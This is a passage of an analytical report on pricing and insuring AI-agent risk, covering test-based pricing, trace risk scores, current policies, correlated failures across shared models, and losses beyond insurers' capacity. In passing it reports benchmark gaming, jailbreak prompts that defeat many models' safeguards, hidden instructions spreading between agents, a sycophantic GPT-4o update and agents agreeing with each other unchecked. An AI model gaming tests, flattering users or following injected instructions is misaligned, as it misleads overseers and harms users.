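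An insurer that prices on the average failure rate could accept fewer trials. With the Jeffreys prior, 250,000 trials without a failure are enough to give an average rate of one in 500,000, though this estimate depends a good deal on the prior.

Agent Insured, an unsigned market guide, reports that the audit behind AIUC's policies included more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. If 5,000 realistic trials produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 1,700. At that rate the bank could have 1,200 claims a year, costing $60 million. The comparison is a little unfair to AIUC, because adversarial tests are designed to find weaknesses, not to measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

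Most mistakes never become claims, so the insurer also needs to know how often one does. That figure has to come from claims records, which the insurer doesn't have. Suppose an AI agent mishandles ten of 5,000 realistic requests, or one in 500. Ten failures are enough to estimate the error rate to within a factor of about two. If one mistake in 1,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect one claim per 500,000 requests. If one in 200 does, it should expect one per 100,000, and the premium should be five times as high.

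The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of customers' requests involve a dead customer's account, where the agent makes a costly mistake once in 5,000 requests, and the rest are harmless. Overall, that is one claim per 500,000 requests. If the testers never thought of dead customers, they could run 1.5 million trials and never see the mistake. Repeating 1,500 prompts a thousand times each would not make up for the missing cases. Some failures also appear only in long conversations. Trout and colleagues warn that a safeguard that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth, so a trial may have to be a whole conversation.

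### Pricing from an agent's own records

Logs of an agent's work are another source of data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices a single task from its trace, the record of every file the agent opened, command it ran and message it sent. The paper argues that pricing the model alone makes little sense because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank.

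Their method gives each action a risk score:

*risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)*

Reach is how much the action affects, and attribution is how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the logs. The rest of the score is multiplied by irreversibility, which is zero for an action that only reads a file, so that action scores zero.

In a worked example, an agent repairs some faulty code and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten steps only read files. Editing the code gets a risk score of 0.08, and the database update gets 0.62 because it overwrites real records without a trial run. The method gives 60 per cent of the weight to the average score and 40 per cent to the highest, which produces a total of 0.29. A standard curve converts this into a 22 per cent chance of failure. The curve's settings are defaults and do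 not come from claims.

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is

*1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324*

The $18,327 is meant to be the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, but it looks too low. If there is a 22 per cent chance of a loss that averages $29,200, the worst 5 per cent must average at least that much, and the premium should be about $15,600 or more. At either premium, no sensible firm would pay over 40 per cent of the amount at stake to insure a single job when it could copy the database first. Under a rule that Xu and colleagues suggest, the system would halt the agent just before the update.

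Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks, for customers ranging from read-only users to financial firms.

| Pricing method | Average error per task |
|---|---|
| One flat price for the product | $17,700 |
| Price based on the customer, task and trace | $569 |

Under the flat price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while some financial tasks were underpriced by up to $55,000. In a further simulation, the low-risk customers left and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest firms. This is the adverse selection that threatened the paint-factory insurer.

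The fall in the error is less impressive than it looks. The simulation set each task's true chance of failure and generated the trace from it with a little random noise, so the pricing method was recovering a number the simulation had put there. The method also used the trace of the task it was pricing, but an insurer selling an annual policy has to quote before the work begins and can use only earlier traces.

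The result was much weaker on real logs. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 traces from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks done by coding agents, and checked whether failed tasks had higher scores than successful ones. In pairs of one failed and one successful task, the failed task had the higher score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network trained on the same records reached 68 per cent, but its predictions would be harder for an insurer to explain to a customer.

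The traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. On 1,000 of the real traces, changing the premium did not affect losses, because it only changed who paid. Xu and colleagues also simulated a rule that intervened, for instance by calling in a human reviewer, whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. The rule intervened in 19 per cent of tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every use of a dangerous tool intervened more often, but that average was higher, at about $5,000.

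Fixed rules turned the coding logs into dollar losses, so these losses are not real claims either. The share of each loss that an intervention prevents is also assumed, and a reviewer too busy to read the log properly would prevent much less. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses. They present their results as a comparison of methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

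In the simulation, without outside capital or reinsurance, premiums with the tail loading from the database example covered claims and administration only about 24 per cent of the time. A loading more than three times as large raised this to 80 per cent but drove away buyers.

The method applies only to agents with a defined job and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that improve themselves or set their own goals, because such agents' past work is a poor guide to what they will do next. These agents may also cause the largest losses.

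### What insurers sell now

In May 2026, Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. They found that policies covered some losses explicitly, covered others only by not mentioning them, and excluded the rest. According to Trout and colleagues, explicit cover usually comes as an addition to an existing policy, often with its own low limit, or as a separate AI policy with a limit of up to $50 million.

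AIUC sells the separate kind of policy. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported its launch in July 2025, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* adds that established insurers back its policies. In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC certifies agents against a standard with 50 requirements.

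Its competitors include Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's market. Insure Your Agent, another unsigned guide, gives Armilla's limit as $25 million per occurrence and names Chaucer and Axis Capital as its backers. The guide also lists Apollo, Atrium and QBE as the backers of Testudo, a more recent entrant. HSB, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small American businesses in March 2026. Larger insurers have mostly adjusted their existing products. The Royal Gazette reports that Axa XL, Hiscox and Beazley are using add-ons and industry-specific policies to clarify what they cover.

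A policy's trigger, the event that makes it pay, affects how useful tests are for pricing. A claim against the policyholder normally triggers a liability policy. A performance guarantee pays when a system falls short of an agreed standard, such as when a fraud detector misses more than 2 per cent of frauds. Nobody has to sue, and the insurer can measure almost exactly what it is insuring. A few insurers have sold such guarantees for years. They suit narrow systems with a clear score, but they do little for a stranger the system injures.

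Exclusions can remove much of the cover that a buyer wants. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model, including hallucinations. This protects the insurer from a fault that affects all its customers. But a firm that buys cover for false statements may then be insured only for those its own software caused. In the earlier example of the repair agent, the developer's instructions caused nearly all the missed emergencies, so the exclusion probably would not apply. If the model alone had missed most of them, the insurer would have had a decent argument for refusing to pay. Trout and colleagues concede that without good technical logs, such exclusions just move the uncertainty from the policy into the claims process.

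Present coverage limits are roughly 10 to 100 times lower than Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need. Insurers also have no agreed way to set the price. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes approaches with little in common and argues that, without independent evaluation of models, underwriters are charging for uncertainty instead of risk.

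### Bad tests and changing models

Gallagher Re, which arranges cover for insurers and so has an interest in the market's growth, thinks current tests are not good enough for underwriting. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security, says benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. An insurer wants to know how a model fails, how often, and whether other models would fail in the same way.

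Developers can also train models, deliberately or not, on the material that benchmarks use, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. If developers all aim at the same narrow tests, their models may become more alike, and the insurer's customers more likely to fail at the same time. Insurance discounts would give developers another reason to prepare for known tests, since passing one could save a firm $97,500 a year.

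Private tests that change often would help, but the insurer needs access to the system. Pocock gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. Restricting access to a dangerous model is reasonable, but it can also exclude the people who would estimate its risk. Gallagher Re expects insurers without access to charge extra for what they can't see, or to treat a developer's size and brand as evidence of safety.

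Even a good test goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose the bank's agent gets a new model every three months. Each version will take about 500,000 actions in real use, and the insurer would need three times as many clean trials, or 1.5 million, to test it. At an invented price of 10 cents per trial, four rounds of testing would cost $600,000 a year, more than the whole premium. An insurer could spread the cost by testing the underlying model once for many customers, but that would not show how each customer's instructions affect the model's behavior.

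Trout and colleagues recommend a full audit every year and smaller tests more often, perhaps every quarter. Customers would have time to fix problems between audits, and those that didn't would risk a higher premium or losing their cover at renewal. This seems a sensible way to catch obvious deterioration. But it can't confirm a claim rate of one in 500,000, so the insurer will still have to guess, and the premium will probably be wrong for any particular firm.

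### The example of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have faced many of the same problems for two decades. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would find out which defences worked and charge safer firms less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly did not happen. Most insurers set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security can expect to pay about the same.

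Part of the reason is that insurers rely on questionnaires. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Finding those accounts takes an expert with access to the firm's computers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that asks for months of agent logs may lose the customer to one that asks only for a completed questionnaire.

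Cyber insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. Firms did not have to report most attacks, attackers changed their methods, and the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which defences had failed. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more difficulty with AI, where there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They make an exception for harms such as driverless-car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require reports, audits and tests directly.

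Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) is also doubtful about historical data but argues that disclosure rules could let insurers price more AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reaches a similar conclusion to Schwarcz and Wolff's about the past. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good system for checking what their customers did.

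Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have largely agreed on some defences to require, including multi-factor authentication. Requiring a defence can make a firm safer even if the insurer doesn't know how much to reduce the premium for it. But the insurer has to know that the defence works, and there is still little evidence of this for AI agents.

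The discounts that Trout and colleagues mention also show that some cyber insurers consider security, but a firm can save at most 25 per cent. If the bank could halve its claims by spending $150,000 a year, the formula would cut its premium by $195,000, making the spending worthwhile. The maximum discount would save it only $97,500, which is less than it would spend.

Loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) show that cyber insurers have at least priced the business well enough to make money. Trout considers 40 to 60 per cent a normal target. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the American cyber market's ratio was 32.4 per cent. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had allowed for large attacks, but by Trout's own standard a ratio below 40 per cent suggests that they were charging too much. The cyber ratio also leaves out the part of NotPetya's cost that fell on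 property policies.

Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and have since fallen back. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it if the jump in ransomware claims began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say.

An insurer can also have a healthy loss ratio while pricing individual firms poorly. Suppose a careful firm costs its insurer $100,000 a year in claims and a careless one $300,000. If both pay $400,000 in premiums, the overall ratio is 50 per cent, which is on target, but the careful firm gets no discount for its lower claims. Trout accepts that the market's ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each policyholder.

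Trout and colleagues offer better evidence that some insurers reduce losses. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratio between the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware was spreading. They attribute the gap to how the better insurers chose customers and helped them with security. Some gap is inevitable, because they sorted the insurers by the same ratio they were comparing and the groups are small. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses grew by about 70 per cent over four years among insured firms, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. That difference is large enough to take seriously, although insured firms may have been more careful to begin with.

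Trout's other reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that crude prices can still limit how much a firm does, even if they don't affect how careful it is. The bank's $390,000 premium is 19.5 cents per action. If the insurer charges by the action, the bank has a reason not to use the agent for a task worth only 10 cents. But this works only if the premium rises with use, as workers' compensation premiums rise with payroll. Revenue is a poor measure of AI activity, since a bank whose premium depends on revenue could double its agent's workload, or switch the agent off, and pay the same. Usage should be easier to measure than safety, since many model providers already record it to bill their customers.

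## One failure, many claims: shared AI models

Tests and usage records help an insurer price one customer's AI system, but a thousand well-tested systems can still fail together if they all depend on the same model. Factory accidents mostly happen one at a time. Among the 1,000 paint factories in the earlier example, where the insurer expects two explosions a year, the chance of ten or more is about one in 20,000. Even if every factory has the same faulty valve, the valves wear out at different times, so the first explosion prompts the other owners to check theirs. A faulty update to an AI model can reach all the provider's customers on the same day. A repair can also reach them all on the same day, which is faster than a valve maker could replace every valve.

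### What policyholders share

Trout and colleagues list several ways one cause could produce many AI claims. The main ones differ in how quickly losses would spread and what would stop them.

| Cause | What policyholders share | How fast losses spread | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model defect | One provider's model | At once, though people may take months to notice | Withdrawing the update; backup models |
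| Cloud outage | The data centres that run the models | Within minutes | Repairs, usually within hours |
| Common vulnerability | A weakness in many models or tools | As fast as attackers can exploit it | Patches, if they arrive first |
| Interacting agents | Markets, websites or code that agents read and change | Possibly within seconds | Trading halts and caps on usage |
| Court ruling | A rule about who is liable | Changes open claims that day, but payments take years | Jurisdiction, new statutes and time limits |

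OpenAI's GPT-4o model had a mild defect in 2025. OpenAI had updated the model to be more agreeable, then found that it had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. The company reversed the update after about a week. Many defects also affect only some customers. A model that starts getting tax rules wrong does no harm to a restaurant that uses it to translate menus. Most application developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, but they switch to it when the first model stops answering, not when it keeps giving answers that are subtly wrong.

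A cloud outage is easier to notice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing that AI agents use, so a failure at one of them could take several providers' models offline. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of businesses for about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million. The losses were fairly small partly because many policies pay nothing for the first eight to twelve hours of an outage.

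The same vulnerability can affect customers of competing providers. Researchers have found prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and have shown that hidden instructions could spread from one agent to another. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. So far, security researchers have found most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them on a large scale. One was a flaw that could have leaked customer records through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

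AI is now helping both defenders and attackers work faster. With help from Anthropic's Mythos model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Attackers with a similar model could find the same kind of bugs. The Casualty Actuarial Society published an article, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, suggesting that actuaries reconsider how often they expect cyber losses, especially where many firms depend on one supplier.

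Interacting agents can fail together even when no single system is faulty. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and mostly recovered within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but nobody can pause a large population of agents belonging to different companies. Trout and colleagues describe a small-scale failure in which two agents each correctly identified the same scam. The agents then agreed with each other instead of checking, which left them overconfident. No known failure of this kind has caused a catastrophic loss. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study the problem full-time.

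A court ruling is the slowest of the five. But it can apply to policies the insurer has already sold, as the asbestos rulings did, and a backup model does not protect against that.

### How concentrated is the market?

Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Elsewhere in the same report, they give this as the three companies' share of the market for businesses that connect their own software to a model. The two measures aren't quite the same, and newer surveys show how much the companies' share depends on what is measured.

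*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) gives the highest figure, putting the three companies' share of business spending on model access at 95 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which leads its table. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI well ahead, with about 56 per cent of spending, in *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*. That survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, which also gives the officers' forecast for 2026. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on 162 firms that named their main platform for running agents.

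| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on model access, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% |
| Spending forecast for 2026 (EMARKETER) | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | 68% |

The surveys differ on which company leads, but in all three spending figures the top three received nearly 90 per cent or more. If Menlo's figures are right, accumulation has also worsened more than the combined share suggests. The chance that two randomly chosen dollars of this spending went to the same one of these three providers rose from about 28 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2026.

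Spending figures somewhat overstate the concentration. Menlo finds that open-source models, which firms can often run themselves, receive 4 per cent of spending but do 19 per cent of the work, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

An insurer needs to know what its own customers would lose if a model failed, and it can't work that out from market shares. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, points out that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. The insurer can ask in a questionnaire, but the answer may be out of date within months.

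Some specialists doubt that AI has created a new kind of shared failure. According to CAS's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, members of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter explored the view that AI alone does not produce the single points of failure that usually worry catastrophe modellers, although it probably makes cyber losses more frequent and severe. That is reasonable for firms that use a model to draft emails, since their staff can write them during a week-long outage. It is less convincing for firms that rely on AI agents to carry out their work. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, agents now generate 80 per cent of the traffic, and their traffic has grown 37-fold since overtaking people's in February 2026. OpenRouter is only one channel, and Menlo has invested in it too, but the shift towards agents is hard to dispute.

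### NotPetya

Cyber insurers have already dealt with failures that spread through shared software. In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for filing taxes. The code, called NotPetya, wiped computers and spread through company networks without human help. At the drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and eventually over 40,000.

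The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Insurers' share was roughly $3 billion, most of it under ordinary property policies whose underwriters had not charged for cyberattacks.

Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the United States and Britain had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It held that the exclusion concerned armed conflict, and noted that insurers had not changed the wording for years while cyberattacks became common. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute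 with Zurich in 2022, over more than $100 million, so neither dispute produced a ruling from a state's highest court.

Lloyd's first required property insurers to say whether their policies covered cyberattacks. It then told its cyber insurers that, from March 2023, they must exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. This exclusion protects insurers from another attack like NotPetya only if they can prove that a state backed it.

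Modellers also began to treat self-spreading software as a standard catastrophe. In a 2019 scenario from a research project backed by Lloyd's, a contagious email infects over 600,000 businesses within a day. The attack costs them $85 billion to $193 billion, of which insurers pay $10 billion to $27 billion.

### CrowdStrike

The next big test was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the repair over the internet, so technicians had to fix each one in person.

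Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The worldwide total was certainly higher. About a quarter of the 500 were affected, and they lost $44 million on average. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the losses, because large companies had high deductibles and policy limits that were low relative to their losses.

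| Event or scenario | Total loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10bn | About $3bn | About 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (largest US companies) | $5.4bn | $0.5bn–$1.1bn | 10–20% |
| Contagious email scenario, 2019 | $85bn–$193bn | $10bn–$27bn | 12–14% |

Early estimates of the insured loss across the whole market ranged from $300 million, the low end of Guy Carpenter's range, to $1.5 billion, the high end of CyberCube's, a fivefold difference even though the event had already happened. The event still gave modellers a real accident to compare with their simulated ones. It also made insurers look harder at "system failure" cover, which pays for outages that nobody caused deliberately, and at how many hours a customer must wait before the policy pays.

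Both events are imperfect guides to AI liability because most of the insured losses were first-party losses, meaning the policyholders' own lost income and damaged systems. If a shared AI model gives bad medical advice, the claims will come from injured third parties, take longer to arrive and require proof of fault. But in either case, the firm that caused the damage may pay little. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million.

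### Putting numbers on an AI scenario

Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families, from copyright disputes to physical accidents. Supply-chain failures, which include the withdrawal of a model, are the family most likely to affect many firms at once. Their example is Fable 5, which the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw in June 2026. The model had been available for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it. It returned on 1 July.

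The framework identifies events but doesn't estimate what they would cost, so a catastrophe model needs a few more steps. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders and the government orders an established AI model withdrawn for ten days.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use the model | Half | 5,000 firms |
| Firms that cannot trade without it | One in five of those | 1,000 firms |
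| Firms with no working backup | 40 per cent of those | 400 firms |
| Total loss | $100,000 a day for ten days | $400m |
| Firms with cover for a supplier's outage | Half | 200 firms |
| Insured loss | Up to $500,000 each, after a 12-hour wait | $100m |

The loss per firm is $1 million, and insurance pays a quarter of the total. The scenario counts only lost income because that usually makes up most of the loss in an outage. In a 2019 Guy Carpenter and CyberCube study of 23 cyber catastrophes, business interruption made up 92 per cent of the insured cost of a long failure at a major cloud provider, as Carrier Management (2019) reported.

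If these customers pay $200 million a year in premiums, the event adds 50 percentage points to the insurer's loss ratio. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* estimates only a low single-digit percentage chance that the loss ratio will rise 30 points above plan in a given year.

The assumption about backups is probably the weakest. If Anthropic's models disappeared and all its customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's business would have to grow by nearly 180 per cent overnight, judging by Menlo's spending figures. Trout and colleagues note that model providers don't yet have the big cloud companies' record of staying online. If the surge made the second provider fail too, all 1,000 dependent firms would stop trading, raising the total loss to $1 billion and the insured loss to $250 million.

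The loss also depends on how long the outage lasts. If the model came back after three days, the total loss would be $120 million, of which $50 million would be insured. According to the trade publication Artemis, CyberCube thinks a firm's ability to recover may come to matter more for this kind of loss than its defences against attack. If a government order caused the outage, the insured loss could be zero, because cyber policies commonly exclude such losses. If anyone had been relying on Fable 5, its withdrawal would have raised the question of whether this exclusion applied.

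An insurer can use a scenario like this to decide which facts to collect first. Trout and colleagues want modellers to publish many such scenarios, with loss estimates for events expected once in 100 or 250 years. They say nobody systematically tracks even the first input, the share of agents that rely on each provider.

### Is a shared model like a hurricane?

Leung and colleagues consider reliance on a few AI models the only new kind of problem among the boundary cases they examine. Hurricanes also hit thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers cover them. But the failure of a shared model has no equivalent to wind speed, and they argue that, unlike a hurricane, it also has no outside trigger.

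The argument about triggers is weak. To an insurer and its customers, a provider's mistake also comes from outside, and Leung and colleagues themselves say that customers can't control the provider's behaviour. A more practical difference is how stable the risk is. Insurers can still learn a lot about next year's storms from a century of records, but a provider's record may be little help in judging its next model.

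An outage can be measured by how many customers lose service and for how long, and insurers already use hours in their policies. There is no similar measure for a model that gives wrong answers for three months, because the damage depends on who believed which answers.

Leung and colleagues also apply the standard tests of insurability. They argue that every policyholder using a failed model would face a claim at the same time, but past software failures suggest that many would not. In 2020 about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that Russian spies had tampered with. The spies then broke into only about 100 companies, and one estimate put insured losses at $90 million.

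They then argue that the maximum loss has no bound, because the number of users keeps growing. That may be true for society, but an insurer can't lose more than the limits on the policies it has sold, plus any legal costs it has agreed to pay beyond those limits. The total may be ruinous, but the insurer can calculate it if it knows which policies would cover the loss, which it often doesn't. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that a September 2026 RAND study of insurers' filings found that most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly.

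Their last objection is that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss. They give no figures, but the premium rose almost eightfold in the earlier shared-event example. That supports their objection unless the event is rarer than in that example or the same capital can back other risks.

Geography may be a better reason to think AI is harder to insure than hurricanes. An insurer that covers too many houses in Florida can sell fewer policies there, and a reinsurer can balance Florida storms against Japanese earthquakes. But the same AI model serves customers in both places, so one failure could cause claims in both. If two providers take 86 per cent of spending, as Menlo's figures imply, an insurer that wants to spread its risk across providers has few alternatives.

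Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance. The CrowdStrike outage came close to that description, although CrowdStrike is not a model provider, and cyber insurance kept getting cheaper afterwards. But the outage was short and obvious, so it offers much less reassurance about a fault that nobody notices.

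### Limits and exclusions

For now, insurers control their exposure mainly by selling low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and by excluding large failures at model providers. A policy limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims. If 1,000 customers each have a $25 million limit, one event could in theory cost the insurer $25 billion. To cap the total, the insurer needs a limit on the combined claims from one provider's failure. Leung and colleagues expect such caps to appear soon. They found no public product that covers a shared failure across many insurers' customers, and investors have no agreed measure on which to base a catastrophe bond.

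Munich Re's performance guarantees include some protection for the insurer. The price rises with usage, and each guarantee has its own limit. Customers also report results regularly, so Munich Re may notice a cluster of failures before it becomes expensive.

When a policy caps the payout per event, the amount paid depends on what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two. Suppose a faulty model leads to 40 claims of $1 million each against an application developer, whose policy pays up to $10 million per event after a $2 million deductible. The insurer pays $10 million if the claims count as one event, but nothing if they count as 40, because each claim is smaller than the deductible. Courts often group losses by time and place, but that is little help when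 the errors happen in 40 cities over six months. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy should specify what links losses into one event, for example by stating whether similar errors traceable to one bad dataset count as a single loss.

One failure can also cause claims under several kinds of policy. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that presents four loss scenarios, one of which is an outage at a critical AI provider. The report says each scenario involves different policies but does not specify which. An insurer that caps its cyber losses from a provider could still face professional liability claims when that provider fails.

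Trout and colleagues recommend excluding the provider's failures altogether, which looks simpler. Insurers can enforce the exclusion fairly easily for an outage, because the large providers publish when their services fail. But for a wrong answer, the insurer has to show that the model was more likely to blame than anything the customer built on top of it.

That takes the same logs and repeated tests as the example of the missed carbon monoxide alarm. An investigator may also have to check the documents that the agent consulted and, if the developer gave the model extra training, the accuracy of the training data. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without good logs. The Merck case should also worry insurers, because they lost on the wording even though the government had publicly named a culprit.

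If 800 customers claim over the same fault, the insurer can save money by testing the model once and using the result in every case. It would still have to check each customer's instructions, because some customers may have caused their own losses and would therefore be covered.

Where the exclusion works, the insurer stays solvent and the customer bears a loss it could not have prevented. If the customer can't pay, the people it harmed bear the loss instead. The exclusion also weakens the incentive to prepare. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on a tested backup model is less likely to suffer losses in a provider's outage, but its insurer has no reason to give it a discount because the policy doesn't cover those losses.

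## Losses larger than private insurers can pay

Policy limits and exclusions protect insurers, but somebody still bears the losses above them. Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

*0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year*

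This is the judgment-proof problem again, on a much larger scale than the paint factory's. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of the accident would save society $500 million a year but save the firm only $25 million. The firm has even less reason to make the accident smaller, because shrinking the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion would cut expected harm by $900 million a year without changing the firm's expected liability.

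### What developers and insurers could pay

Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that any company can insure by combining several policies. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could easily have paid it, but most start-ups probably could not. Some start-ups have since become far richer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than six times that liability.

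A $1 trillion loss would still bankrupt Anthropic, and the victims might not receive the whole $131 billion. The company has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing. In an American bankruptcy, suppliers whose contracts are broken generally rank equally with injured people. If the suppliers claimed all $800 billion, every creditor would get about 7 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $73 billion. Suppliers could resell much of the computing, so their claims would probably be smaller.

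Insurers could not cover the shortfall. Trout puts the capital behind all American property and liability insurance at about $1.1 trillion, so one such accident would use up nearly all of it.

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told them that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company thinks insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

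Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't an estimate. Smaller losses provide firmer evidence. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, a fifth of that settlement.

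### What a large policy would cost

Trout asked insurers what they would charge a leading developer for catastrophe cover. A few specialist insurers might sell cover with limits up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year. Trout expects that insurers would not offer limits much above $500 million. These figures come from conversations rather than binding quotes.

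A $500 million policy at those rates would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The implied chance of a claim depends on how much of that premium is for claims. The table assumes that any claim uses the whole limit.

| Assumption about the price | At 6% of the limit | At 10% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it pays for claims | 1 in 17 | 1 in 10 |
| 60 per cent of it pays for claims | 1 in 28 | 1 in 17 |
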